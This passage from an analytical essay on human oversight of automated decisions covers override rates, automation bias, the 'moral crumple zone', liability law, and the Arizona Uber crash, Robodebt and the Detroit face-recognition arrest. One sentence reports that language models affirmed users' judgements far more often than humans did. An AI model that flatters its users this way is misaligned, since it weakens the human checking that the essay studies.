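When a household's income is at stake, a factor of four seems easy to accept, but a factor of twelve is more debatable. The agency could also improve the balance by helping her reverse fewer right flags. If she reversed only 2.5 percent of them, the factor in the middle row would fall to about two, the same as if she caught twice the share of wrong flags. Training that only teaches overseers to be suspicious may lead them to reverse more right flags along with more wrong ones, leaving the balance no better.

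The example also shows why the override rate is a poor measure of oversight. If 3 percent of flags are wrong, this caseworker overrides about 18 flags a day, or 6 percent, while a perfect caseworker would override nine, or 3 percent. An auditor who took frequent overrides as a sign of independence would prefer the worse caseworker and might suspect the perfect one of rubber-stamping. Someone who reversed 6 percent of flags at random would have the same override rate as the first caseworker but would correct a wrong flag only about once every two days.

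A low override rate can thus result from an accurate model, an inattentive reviewer or, as in Poland, rules that make overriding difficult. To find out which, someone has to reinvestigate a sample of cases, including ones the reviewer approved. The ICO treats routine agreement with a system as a warning sign, and it is a sensible reason to investigate an organisation. But if regulators used the override rate as a test, organisations could pass by telling staff to override more.

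### Causes of failure that a statute can reach

Overseers may fail to catch wrong outputs because they lack time, information or authority, because their employer rewards agreeing with the machine, or because they trust it too much. A statute can do more about some of these causes than others.

Time is the easiest to regulate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on automated advice. A law could limit the number of files per reviewer, and an inspector could check compliance by dividing the number of files by the number of reviewers. If the benefits agency had to allow ten minutes for each file, it would need seven caseworkers for its 300 flags instead of one. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires enough staff for oversight but does not set a figure. Such rules cannot ensure that reviewers use the time they are given.

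A time requirement can also change what an organisation chooses to automate. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for denying a claim, which involves a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna expected that adding a nervous system test to the PXDX list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a proper review would have cost. An insurer that had to review these claims properly would probably have kept paying them, so the rule would have protected patients by making denials too expensive, without any doctor catching an error.

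A statute can also require that reviewers have access to information. The Allegheny workers could consult the original records, whereas former employees say that Cigna's doctors saw no patient files. California's SB 1120 already lists what a clinician must consider. An explanation of the model's score is a poor substitute for the file because it adds little new information about the claimant. If a crucial letter never reached the file, only a duty to ask the claimant would help.

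Overseers also lack information about how their decisions turn out. The recruiters and lenders in the European study complained that they were not told whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. A caseworker who never learns which suspensions a tribunal reversed cannot know whether her doubts were justified. A law could require the agency to tell her, which would cost little, but she would still hear only about claimants who appealed.

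A statute can easily grant formal authority, but it can also restrict it, as the Polish rules do. Requiring approval for an override discourages some people but doesn't necessarily stop them. In Allegheny County, about a third of the cases marked as mandatory were not investigated, although each of those decisions needed a supervisor's consent. Informal pressure from managers, like that in some Polish job centres, is harder to address by law.

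A statute can change only some incentives. A legislature can ban targets that reward approvals and protect overseers who disagree with the system, as the Platform Work Directive does. It cannot easily stop the organisation from gaining when the overseer agrees. Cigna saves money on each denial, and the recruiters who spoke to Gaudeul and colleagues expressed no wish to challenge their employers' guidelines. Better incentives would also not remove an overseer's own prejudices, but a law could require the organisation to compare how often its reviewers override the system for different groups of people, which would reveal some cases of selective adherence.

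Automation bias is the hardest of these causes to legislate against, since even training does not eliminate it. A statute can do more by regulating the conditions in which the bias develops. For example, it could require reviewers to record a preliminary view before they see the system's output, which improved decisions in some experiments that Green cites. The benefits agency would first have to stop sending its caseworker only flagged files, because the caseworker knows the system's output as soon as a file arrives.

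Holding overseers accountable may help them catch wrong outputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. Premise 4 may therefore depend partly on premise 5. A forum that questions overseers could make them better at their work, provided it examines their approvals as well as their overrides.

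## Who is blamed when an overseen decision goes wrong

Premise 5 of the argument for oversight mandates requires that the consequences a forum imposes match how much control the overseer or the organisation had. Critics suspect that the consequences often fall instead on whichever employee worked most directly with the automated system. Madeleine Elish gives the best-known account of how this happens.

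### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who bear the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish deliberately inverts the comparison, since a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

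Elish develops the idea from two accidents, comparing what investigators learned with what the press reported. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Plant managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. But within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

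The other accident is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned much further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

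According to Elish, existing rules and certification standards led to the pilot being blamed. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If it gives that time and the handover still goes wrong, the pilot is formally the only component that can have failed.

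Elish examines how a system's structure and the news coverage deflect responsibility without anyone planning it. She writes that a person may become the scapegoat "accidentally or intentionally", and she does not claim that companies set out to create scapegoats. She states that her subject is how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She chose her two accidents because they fit the pattern, so they can show how it works but not how common it is.

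Elish also offers a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because a software fault made it show technicians that a dose had not been delivered when it had. Although the technicians operated the machine, the lawsuits and headlines targeted the manufacturer and its computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already established what was at fault. She expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised event.

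### From pilots to clerks

Like the Air France pilots, the caseworker at the imaginary benefits agency has formal authority over a system she only partly understands. By stating that a trained officer approved the suspension, the agency assigns responsibility to her, much as the rule about the pilot in command assigns it to the pilot.

By Elish's own conditions, though, the public is unlikely to blame the official overseeing the decision. One wrongful suspension doesn't make the news. A thousand may, but they come to light slowly, as the Therac-25 overdoses did, which gives journalists and auditors time to examine the model. The public also never learns the official's name. Australians named Robodebt, which falsely accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, after the machine rather than an official.

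People who oversee automated decisions are probably still blamed when those decisions go wrong, but in private. For example, a manager who receives a complaint might find the caseworker's approval in the log and warn the caseworker, without anyone asking about the month-old payroll data behind the decision. This kind of blame is hard to study because it can happen without publicity, so researchers won't find it by comparing press coverage with accident reports.

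The charge that a human overseer is only there to take the blame combines two claims: that the overseer suffers for something she could not control, and that the organisation escapes responsibility by saying that a human decided. An agency might compensate the claimant in full and then dismiss the caseworker, in which case the overseer suffers but the agency does not escape responsibility. It could also tell the claimant that an officer had reviewed the case, pay nothing, and take no action against the officer. Legislators would need different remedies for the two problems, since protecting staff from unfair discipline does not help a claimant who cannot get compensation.

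### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine, and the human does not always come off worse.

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports the result closest to Elish's prediction. Participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car that two drivers controlled together, each of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both had made mistakes, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. People therefore excuse machines only when a human is also at fault, which is the usual situation after an overseer has missed a system's error.

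Hohenstein and Jung (2020) found the reverse in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, a study of people who exchanged messages with the help of replies suggested by software. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the software and less to the person they had been talking to. An awkward conversation is a much smaller harm than a death or a lost income, so the finding may not extend to official decisions.

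A third experiment is more directly relevant to overseers because it concerns a professional who receives a recommendation. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. If the software had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not lead to similar leniency.

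If tribunals and managers think as these participants did, a caseworker will often be safer agreeing with the model. They would blame both her and the software for a wrongful suspension it recommended, but only her for a mistaken override. That is bad for oversight, though it isn't what one would expect from the scapegoat charge. All three experiments measured laypeople's reactions, mostly to invented stories, and a judge who has to give reasons may react differently.

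### What organisations can be made to pay in the EU

Regulators can fine data controllers under the GDPR, as the Dutch regulator fined Uber, and providers and deployers under the AI Act. The fines go to the state, so someone who has lost their income has to bring a civil claim to seek compensation.

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation a right to compensation from the data controller, and distress can count as damage. But if the caseworker's review was real enough to take the suspension outside Article 22, the claimant has to find a different breach, such as the use of inaccurate data.

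The EU has also rewritten its law on defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the new Product Liability Directive, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability clauses in AI contracts. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Software now counts as a product, and manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Bauer notes that the directive also adds duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

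Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to a victim by showing that someone else's act or omission, such as an overseer's, contributed to the damage. If software proposes a lethal dose and a nurse fails to notice, the company that made the software cannot pay the patient's family less because she missed it. The company could still argue that the product was not defective, because the instructions told hospitals to have every dose checked. It is unclear how far courts will accept a human check as part of what makes a product safe.

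Few people harmed by an administrative decision could claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not purely economic losses such as losing a benefit, a job or a loan. It also targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so an agency that only uses a model it bought would not normally be liable.

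A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and, as Bauer reports, dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025, with no successor planned.

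The loss of the draft directive matters less for overseen decisions than one might expect. Its recitals excluded damage that followed from a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice, on the grounds that the harm could then be traced to a human act. The caseworker's approval, however cursory, would probably have put the claimant outside the directive. Under that draft, at least, the claim that organisations benefit from saying a human decided was close to literally true. They would have remained liable under ordinary national law, but the claimant would have had to prove the case without the directive's help.

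Courts already examine human involvement under the GDPR, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber's risk team. Bauer overlooks this in arguing that, until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply in late 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human behind a system is a real safeguard. But contracts do decide who finally bears the cost of a wrong decision. A provider with a strong market position can require its customers to indemnify it, and a benefits claimant has no say in those terms.

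### Where individuals remain exposed

These rules do not protect the overseer from other kinds of liability. The most likely kind is workplace discipline, which also has the fewest safeguards. The agency that required her to review a file every ninety seconds would also investigate the mistake, judge it and choose the penalty. Even the Platform Work Directive, which protects overseers who override a system, does not extend that protection to an overseer who approved a bad decision because she had no time to read the file.

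Professional regulation applies to people who hold a licence. A doctor who signs a denial of care may have to explain it to a medical board, and her employer cannot take over that duty. This can help the patient, because a licensed doctor is better placed than most clerks to refuse to sign fifty denials in ten seconds. A board that asks why she did not refuse is judging her on something within her control.

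Civil liability for negligence varies by country. Most European systems make employers liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, and some also largely protect the employee. In Germany, Article 34 of the constitution makes the state liable for an official's breach of duty, and the state can recover the money from the official only if she acted with intent or gross negligence. An official who approved 300 suspensions without opening a file might seem grossly negligent, but less so if she had an email from her manager demanding 300 a day.

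Criminal law carries the heaviest consequences, and it is where employees are most often held liable when their employers are not. The Arizona crash is the clearest example with a known outcome.

### The safety driver in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

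The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her at 39 miles per hour, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*. At that speed a car covers nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. But the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were switched off whenever Uber's software drove, neither of which was Vasquez's choice. Elish cites an expectation that those features would otherwise have stopped the car in time.

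She did control where she looked. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lacking adequate means to address automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine nearly always works correctly. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

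Only Vasquez, the backup driver, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Transport Topics, *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*). Completing probation could leave her with only a misdemeanour, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

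Vasquez was only partly the scapegoat she is often described as. Her only job was to watch the road and she was able to do it, so her case is weak evidence that overseers are blamed for what they could not control. Her probation does not seem excessive for what she neglected, and a caseworker who works through 300 files with full attention and still misses a letter deserves more sympathy. The case is better evidence that organisations escape blame, at least in criminal law, since Uber had far more control over the risk and never stood trial.

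### Robodebt

Robodebt tests premise 5 in the opposite case, because for much of the scheme there was hardly an overseer to blame. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of the disciplinary inquiries that followed. It began as a manual programme and later moved online. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) explains that the system took people's annual income figures from the tax office and averaged them over the fortnights of the year.

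If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appeared to have claimed benefits while working, and had to prove otherwise, typically with old payslips. Previously, a compliance officer had investigated such discrepancies. The Royal Commission that examined the scheme found that its online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". Staff had a formal duty to check notices, but this evidently made little difference.

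The Australian Public Service Commission announced in September 2024 that twelve public servants had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, were former heads of the department that ran the scheme, and the other ten held executive or senior executive posts. The commission found that Campbell had, among other things, failed to make sure that the department sought legal advice, and caused averaging to resume in 2017 when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be inaccurate. It found that Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. The commission contrasted these failures with the actions of front-line staff and junior officers who had raised concerns that nobody listened to.

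The penalties were light compared with the findings. Both former heads had left the public service and could not be sanctioned, though for five years they must disclose the findings if asked when seeking government work. Only four of the twelve were still public servants. The recommended sanctions for them were reprimands, fines and demotions, and one of the four retired before the sanction could take effect.

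On 11 March 2026 the country's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

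The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as social services minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice misleading advice. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) quotes the Greens as saying that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free". Nobody has gone to prison, but "scot-free" is too strong for people whom two inquiries publicly named.

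The state has paid much more than any official. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022 and the refunded or cancelled debts. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose an individual assessment may wait until mid-2028 or later.

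So the organisation was held to account without an overseer, as the hypothetical agency in Northtown could be. But the forums needed years, and officials misled one of them, the Ombudsman, while the scheme was still running. If the Ombudsman had received honest answers in 2017, averaging might have ended two years sooner. A caseworker with a real duty to check each debt might have refused to issue some of them. Given how the department treated junior staff who objected, she would have needed someone outside it to whom she could report the problem. Even speaking to an outside body may lead to mistreatment. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports a staff member's allegation that she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission.

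Robodebt's averaging was itself unlawful, so an official who checked that the software had averaged correctly would still have approved unlawful debts. A human would have helped with individual debts, and some drew the lesson that the scheme lacked one. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

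### A face-recognition arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. He had not been at the shop when the theft happened. The state police had run a blurred image from the shop's security camera through a face-recognition system, which matched it to an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. They sent on the result with a notice that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest, so a detective had to confirm the match by other means.

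He did so by putting the photograph in a line-up and showing it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked out Williams. Her choice added very little evidence, because a system that searches millions of photographs for the one most like a blurred image will tend to find someone who also looks right to a human. The two identifications were therefore bound to agree often, even when both were wrong. Checking where Williams had been that day would have provided independent evidence.

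Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. He sued the city, its police chief and the detective. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to review earlier cases and adopt new rules for arrests. Under these rules, police may not arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition result or a line-up that follows from one.

The detective had much more control than the benefits agency's caseworker, because he chose what evidence to seek and did not have to decide in ninety seconds. If any overseer in these cases could fairly have faced personal consequences, it was the detective, but the city paid. The settlement imposed consequences on the organisation and changed the rule that had allowed a worthless confirmation to count.

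### Control and consequence

| Case | Who | Control held | Consequence borne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona crash | Safety driver | Could watch the road and brake; did not design the system | Conviction for endangerment, three years' probation |
| Arizona crash | Uber | Software, disabled braking, supervision of drivers | No criminal charge; reported settlement; public criticism |
| Robodebt | Junior staff | Could raise concerns, which seniors ignored | No reported code findings; one alleges mistreatment |
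| Robodebt | Two department heads | Could seek legal advice and stop averaging | Named for 25 breaches of the code; beyond sanction |
| Robodebt | Two officials who misled others | Decided what cabinet advisers and the Ombudsman learned | Findings of serious corruption; no referral to prosecutors |
| Robodebt | Australian government | The whole scheme | A$475 million, after earlier payments and refunds |
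| Detroit arrest | Detective | Chose how to confirm the match | Defendant in the lawsuit |
| Detroit arrest | City | Rules and training | $300,000 and new rules |

Consequences matched control poorly in these cases, mostly because senior people with a great deal of control lost little while the organisation paid with public or shareholders' money. The image of the crumple zone does not describe this pattern well. Only in Arizona did the person nearest the machine bear the heaviest penalty, and she had failed to do something within her control. Three cases that attracted years of attention are a poor sample, because a table of such cases would leave out, for example, a clerk who received a warning for a bad approval.

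### Whether the organisation can hide behind a signature

Defenders of oversight mandates have a good answer to the claim that organisations escape responsibility. In the EU, the organisation stays liable whoever approves the decision, and the Court of Justice has ruled out the two most obvious ways to avoid that liability.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), decided in December 2023, a German property company challenged a data protection fine because national law required the regulator to first attribute the breach to an identified individual. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this condition. A company is liable for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, but the breach must be intentional or negligent. A regulator can therefore fine the organisation without deciding whether the caseworker, her manager or the analysts were at fault.

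The *juris* case (C-741/21), decided in April 2024, concerned compensation for a lawyer who kept receiving advertising from a legal database company after objecting to it. The company argued that somebody had failed to follow its instructions. The Court ruled that a data controller cannot escape liability merely by pointing to a failure by a person acting under its authority. An agency that used a claimant's data unlawfully would therefore be unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its caseworker should have noticed.

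All three cases in the table come from outside the EU, so they do not show that these rules fail. Given the judgments and the product liability rule about third parties, there is little support for the claim that the law lets organisations escape fines and civil damages. Criminal law is an exception, because each country decides whether and when a company can commit a crime.

A rule that makes the agency pay the claimant does less for the caseworker who oversaw the decision. The agency can still discipline her afterwards, and the rule might even encourage it to, since a manager who has just approved a large payment will want to explain it. EU law does not generally require an employer to compare the caseworker's share of the blame with the analysts' share or its own.

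It also assumes that someone brings a claim. Elish observes that people may not use their legal rights if they believe the fault was theirs. Similarly, a claimant who reads that a trained officer reviewed her file may conclude that the decision was sound and not challenge it, even though the officer's signature would be no defence in court. Green's point that human oversight lends legitimacy to flawed systems applies here.

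## What an oversight mandate needs to secure accountability

An overseer can fairly answer for a wrong decision only to the extent that she had control over it, and a caseworker with ninety seconds per file has very little. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

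Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power over an outcome, epistemic access to it and self-control is also morally responsible for it, whatever her intentions. So evidence about whether the caseworker could do her job is also evidence about how far a forum can fairly blame her. Each condition comes in degrees, and they leave open how much of each is enough.

### What the caseworker needs and how records could show it

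Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The caseworker can keep a flagged claim in payment, but this power is real only if no supervisor quietly reinstates the suspensions she refuses. Unlike her job description, a list of her last 100 overrides would show whether this happens, provided it recorded how many took effect and who reversed the rest. She has no power over the threshold or the age of the payroll data, so she is not responsible for either.

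Overseers may sense when they have no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. Such feelings prove little about any one office, but an anonymous survey of caseworkers would be an inexpensive way for an inspector to decide which offices to examine.

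Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. The caseworker needs to know that the payroll data are a month old, what a score of 0.8 means, and what happens to a household after she clicks "approve", but she doesn't need to understand the model's code. Stale payroll data are a problem with the system's input, and Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act mentions interpreting a system's output but never its input. The useful records of epistemic access are the log of documents she opened and her answers to a short quiz about the data.

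Those records need dates because knowledge fades. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) observes that people stay competent to oversee a system by doing the work that the system now does for them. Similarly, in Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and were then less able to spot even obvious errors. The agency could counter this by having the caseworker decide a few files each week with no flag or score, and comparing her results from year to year.

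Self-control, in this theory, is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. It depends on the job as well as on willpower. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control through no fault of her own. Timestamps offer some evidence of this. A caseworker who averages 130 seconds a file at nine in the morning and 50 seconds at five in the afternoon is probably tired or behind on her work, and her employer can see the pattern as easily as an inspector can.

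Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to document. The caseworker must want to prevent wrongful suspensions while giving proper weight to other interests, such as the agency's budget. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that directly matches this condition, because the Act regulates what people do more than why they do it. They warn about people who oversee a system while also using it to meet their own targets, like a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. Courts may face the same problem if judges oversee the systems that support their own decisions, an arrangement discussed in *Judges-in-the-loop*.

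Logs cannot record a caseworker's intentions, but an inspector can read her targets and appraisals and infer what the agency wanted from her. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if she must file a report after each override but not after an approval, she may let a doubtful output stand because she fears she could not justify overriding it. Asking her to justify a random share of her approvals as well would reduce that imbalance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' work, adds that designers cannot prevent ill intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the job satisfying.

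Although the conditions describe one person, her employer decides nearly everything in these records: the pace, the training, the targets and what happens to her overrides. Sterz and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework is abstract and that researchers still need to establish how particular working conditions affect each requirement.

### Asking the agency to justify itself first

Several writers conclude that the law should require more of institutions and less of overseers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to "double-check" outputs without giving them the means. They want developers and deployers to support overseers' judgement and counteract the loss of skill. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance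 tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop.

Green has the most developed proposal. He concludes from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies require, so he would make a public agency justify in writing both the algorithm and the human's role before it uses either.

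The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that no algorithm is acceptable for that purpose, however accurate. Green cites campaigns to ban face recognition and predictive policing. If the use is permissible, the agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, applying a higher standard when the stakes are higher. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development process, and rigorous tests have shown that its predictions are accurate and fair.

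| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or wholly algorithmic | Mainly or wholly human; algorithm only where research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or wholly human; algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Human alone |

Green calls for experiments when people and machines are to work together. The benefits agency might first give old files to members of the public, which is quick and cheap, to find out where people go wrong when using the model. It would then repeat the experiment with caseworkers. It could adopt the model only if the caseworkers made better decisions with it than without it and could perform the oversight the agency had planned for them. In 2022, Green knew of no policy that required such a test before use.

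The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 departments have needed the City Council's approval, given after a public discussion of a published report, before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it has responded to them.

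Green's proposal would change what people argue about after something goes wrong. When Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false face match, the police chief blamed the investigation, said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and noted that the force had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green replies that the chief himself had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Under Green's proposal, the force would have had to defend that figure before using the system. Staff would still be accountable, but less so if nobody could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

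*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) raises the main objection. An experiment can establish that overseers prevent injuries more easily than that they protect fundamental rights, because people agree on what an injury is but disagree about which outcomes are fair. A written justification may create an illusion of certainty. This objection is weaker at the benefits agency, where many disputes are about whether somebody had a job. A more practical worry is that reviewers may be given poor information. Australia's cabinet also considered Robodebt, but an official had misled the people preparing the proposal. Publication would help, because outsiders might notice what ministers had not been told.

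### Designing for overseers who fail

Laux starts from the idea in democratic theory that voters can trust a government partly because elections, courts and a separation of powers guard against officials who may be incompetent or corrupt. He proposes applying the same "institutionalised distrust" to overseers, and derives six principles from it.

- Justification: the organisation shows that its overseers are competent, preferably by testing them.
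- Periodical mandates: outside auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide, so that one person's bias or bad motive counts for less.
- Limited competence of institutions: overseers check one another, and no oversight body accumulates too much power.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal, complain or sue when oversight fails.
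- Transparency: the organisation publishes how its oversight works and how overseers performed in tests.

He separates overseers who influence the original decision, like the caseworker, from those who correct it afterwards through reviews, audits and appeals. Some of the principles fit only the second group. Rotation, for example, makes sense for auditors but would mostly waste caseworkers' training.

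Laux acknowledges that rotation removes auditors just as they learn the system, and that limiting a capable body's powers may hand decisions to a less capable one. He expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives, but is less sure how some of them would affect overseers' competence.

The effect of Laux's principle of collective decisions depends on the voting rule. Suppose three caseworkers examine every flag independently, and each reverses 40 percent of wrong flags and 5 percent of right ones. If two must agree to a reversal, the panel reverses about 35 percent of wrong flags, slightly fewer than one caseworker alone, but fewer than 1 percent of right ones. If a single objection is enough, it reverses 78 percent of wrong flags and 14 percent of right ones. Requiring two votes therefore favors the budget, while accepting a single objection favors claimants, and the agency must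 pay three caseworkers under either rule. Laux notes that groups can also amplify their members' errors, which would make these figures too optimistic.

He raises the possibility of new liability claims against overseers who fail intentionally or negligently. Such claims would be fair only against people who had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Otherwise, distrust of overseers would become another way to hold them liable for their employer's choices.

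### Oversight as a matter of relationships

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks the usual debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. Drawing on organisational research by Pakarinen and Huising, she argues that professionals develop expertise by dealing with other people, rather than holding it as a fixed possession, and that their ability to oversee a system also depends on those dealings. She names three kinds of relationship that matter: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

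A precise-looking score can make a professional less inclined to ask a colleague. Chatbots may make this worse. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 percent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. At the benefits agency, three caseworkers who compare notes may realise that the model keeps flagging seasonal workers, a pattern none of them could see from her own files. A call to the analysts might then reveal that the payroll data is a month old, and a claimant might produce the employer's letter if asked.

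This is difficult to turn into law. A statute cannot make colleagues candid, and close colleagues may share a prejudice or a fear of the same manager. Junior staff talked to their seniors about Robodebt, and the seniors ignored them. Spreading oversight across many relationships also makes it harder for a forum to find out who failed. Banks's short essay does not test whether offices with better relationships catch more errors. But a legislature could require the channels she describes, and an inspector could check them. If caseworkers had to report suspected faults to the developers, and the developers had to answer within a month, a register of reports and replies would show who knew about the payroll data and when.

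### A test with 200 planted errors

All these proposals need a way to tell good oversight from bad. Planting errors is the most direct method, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer.

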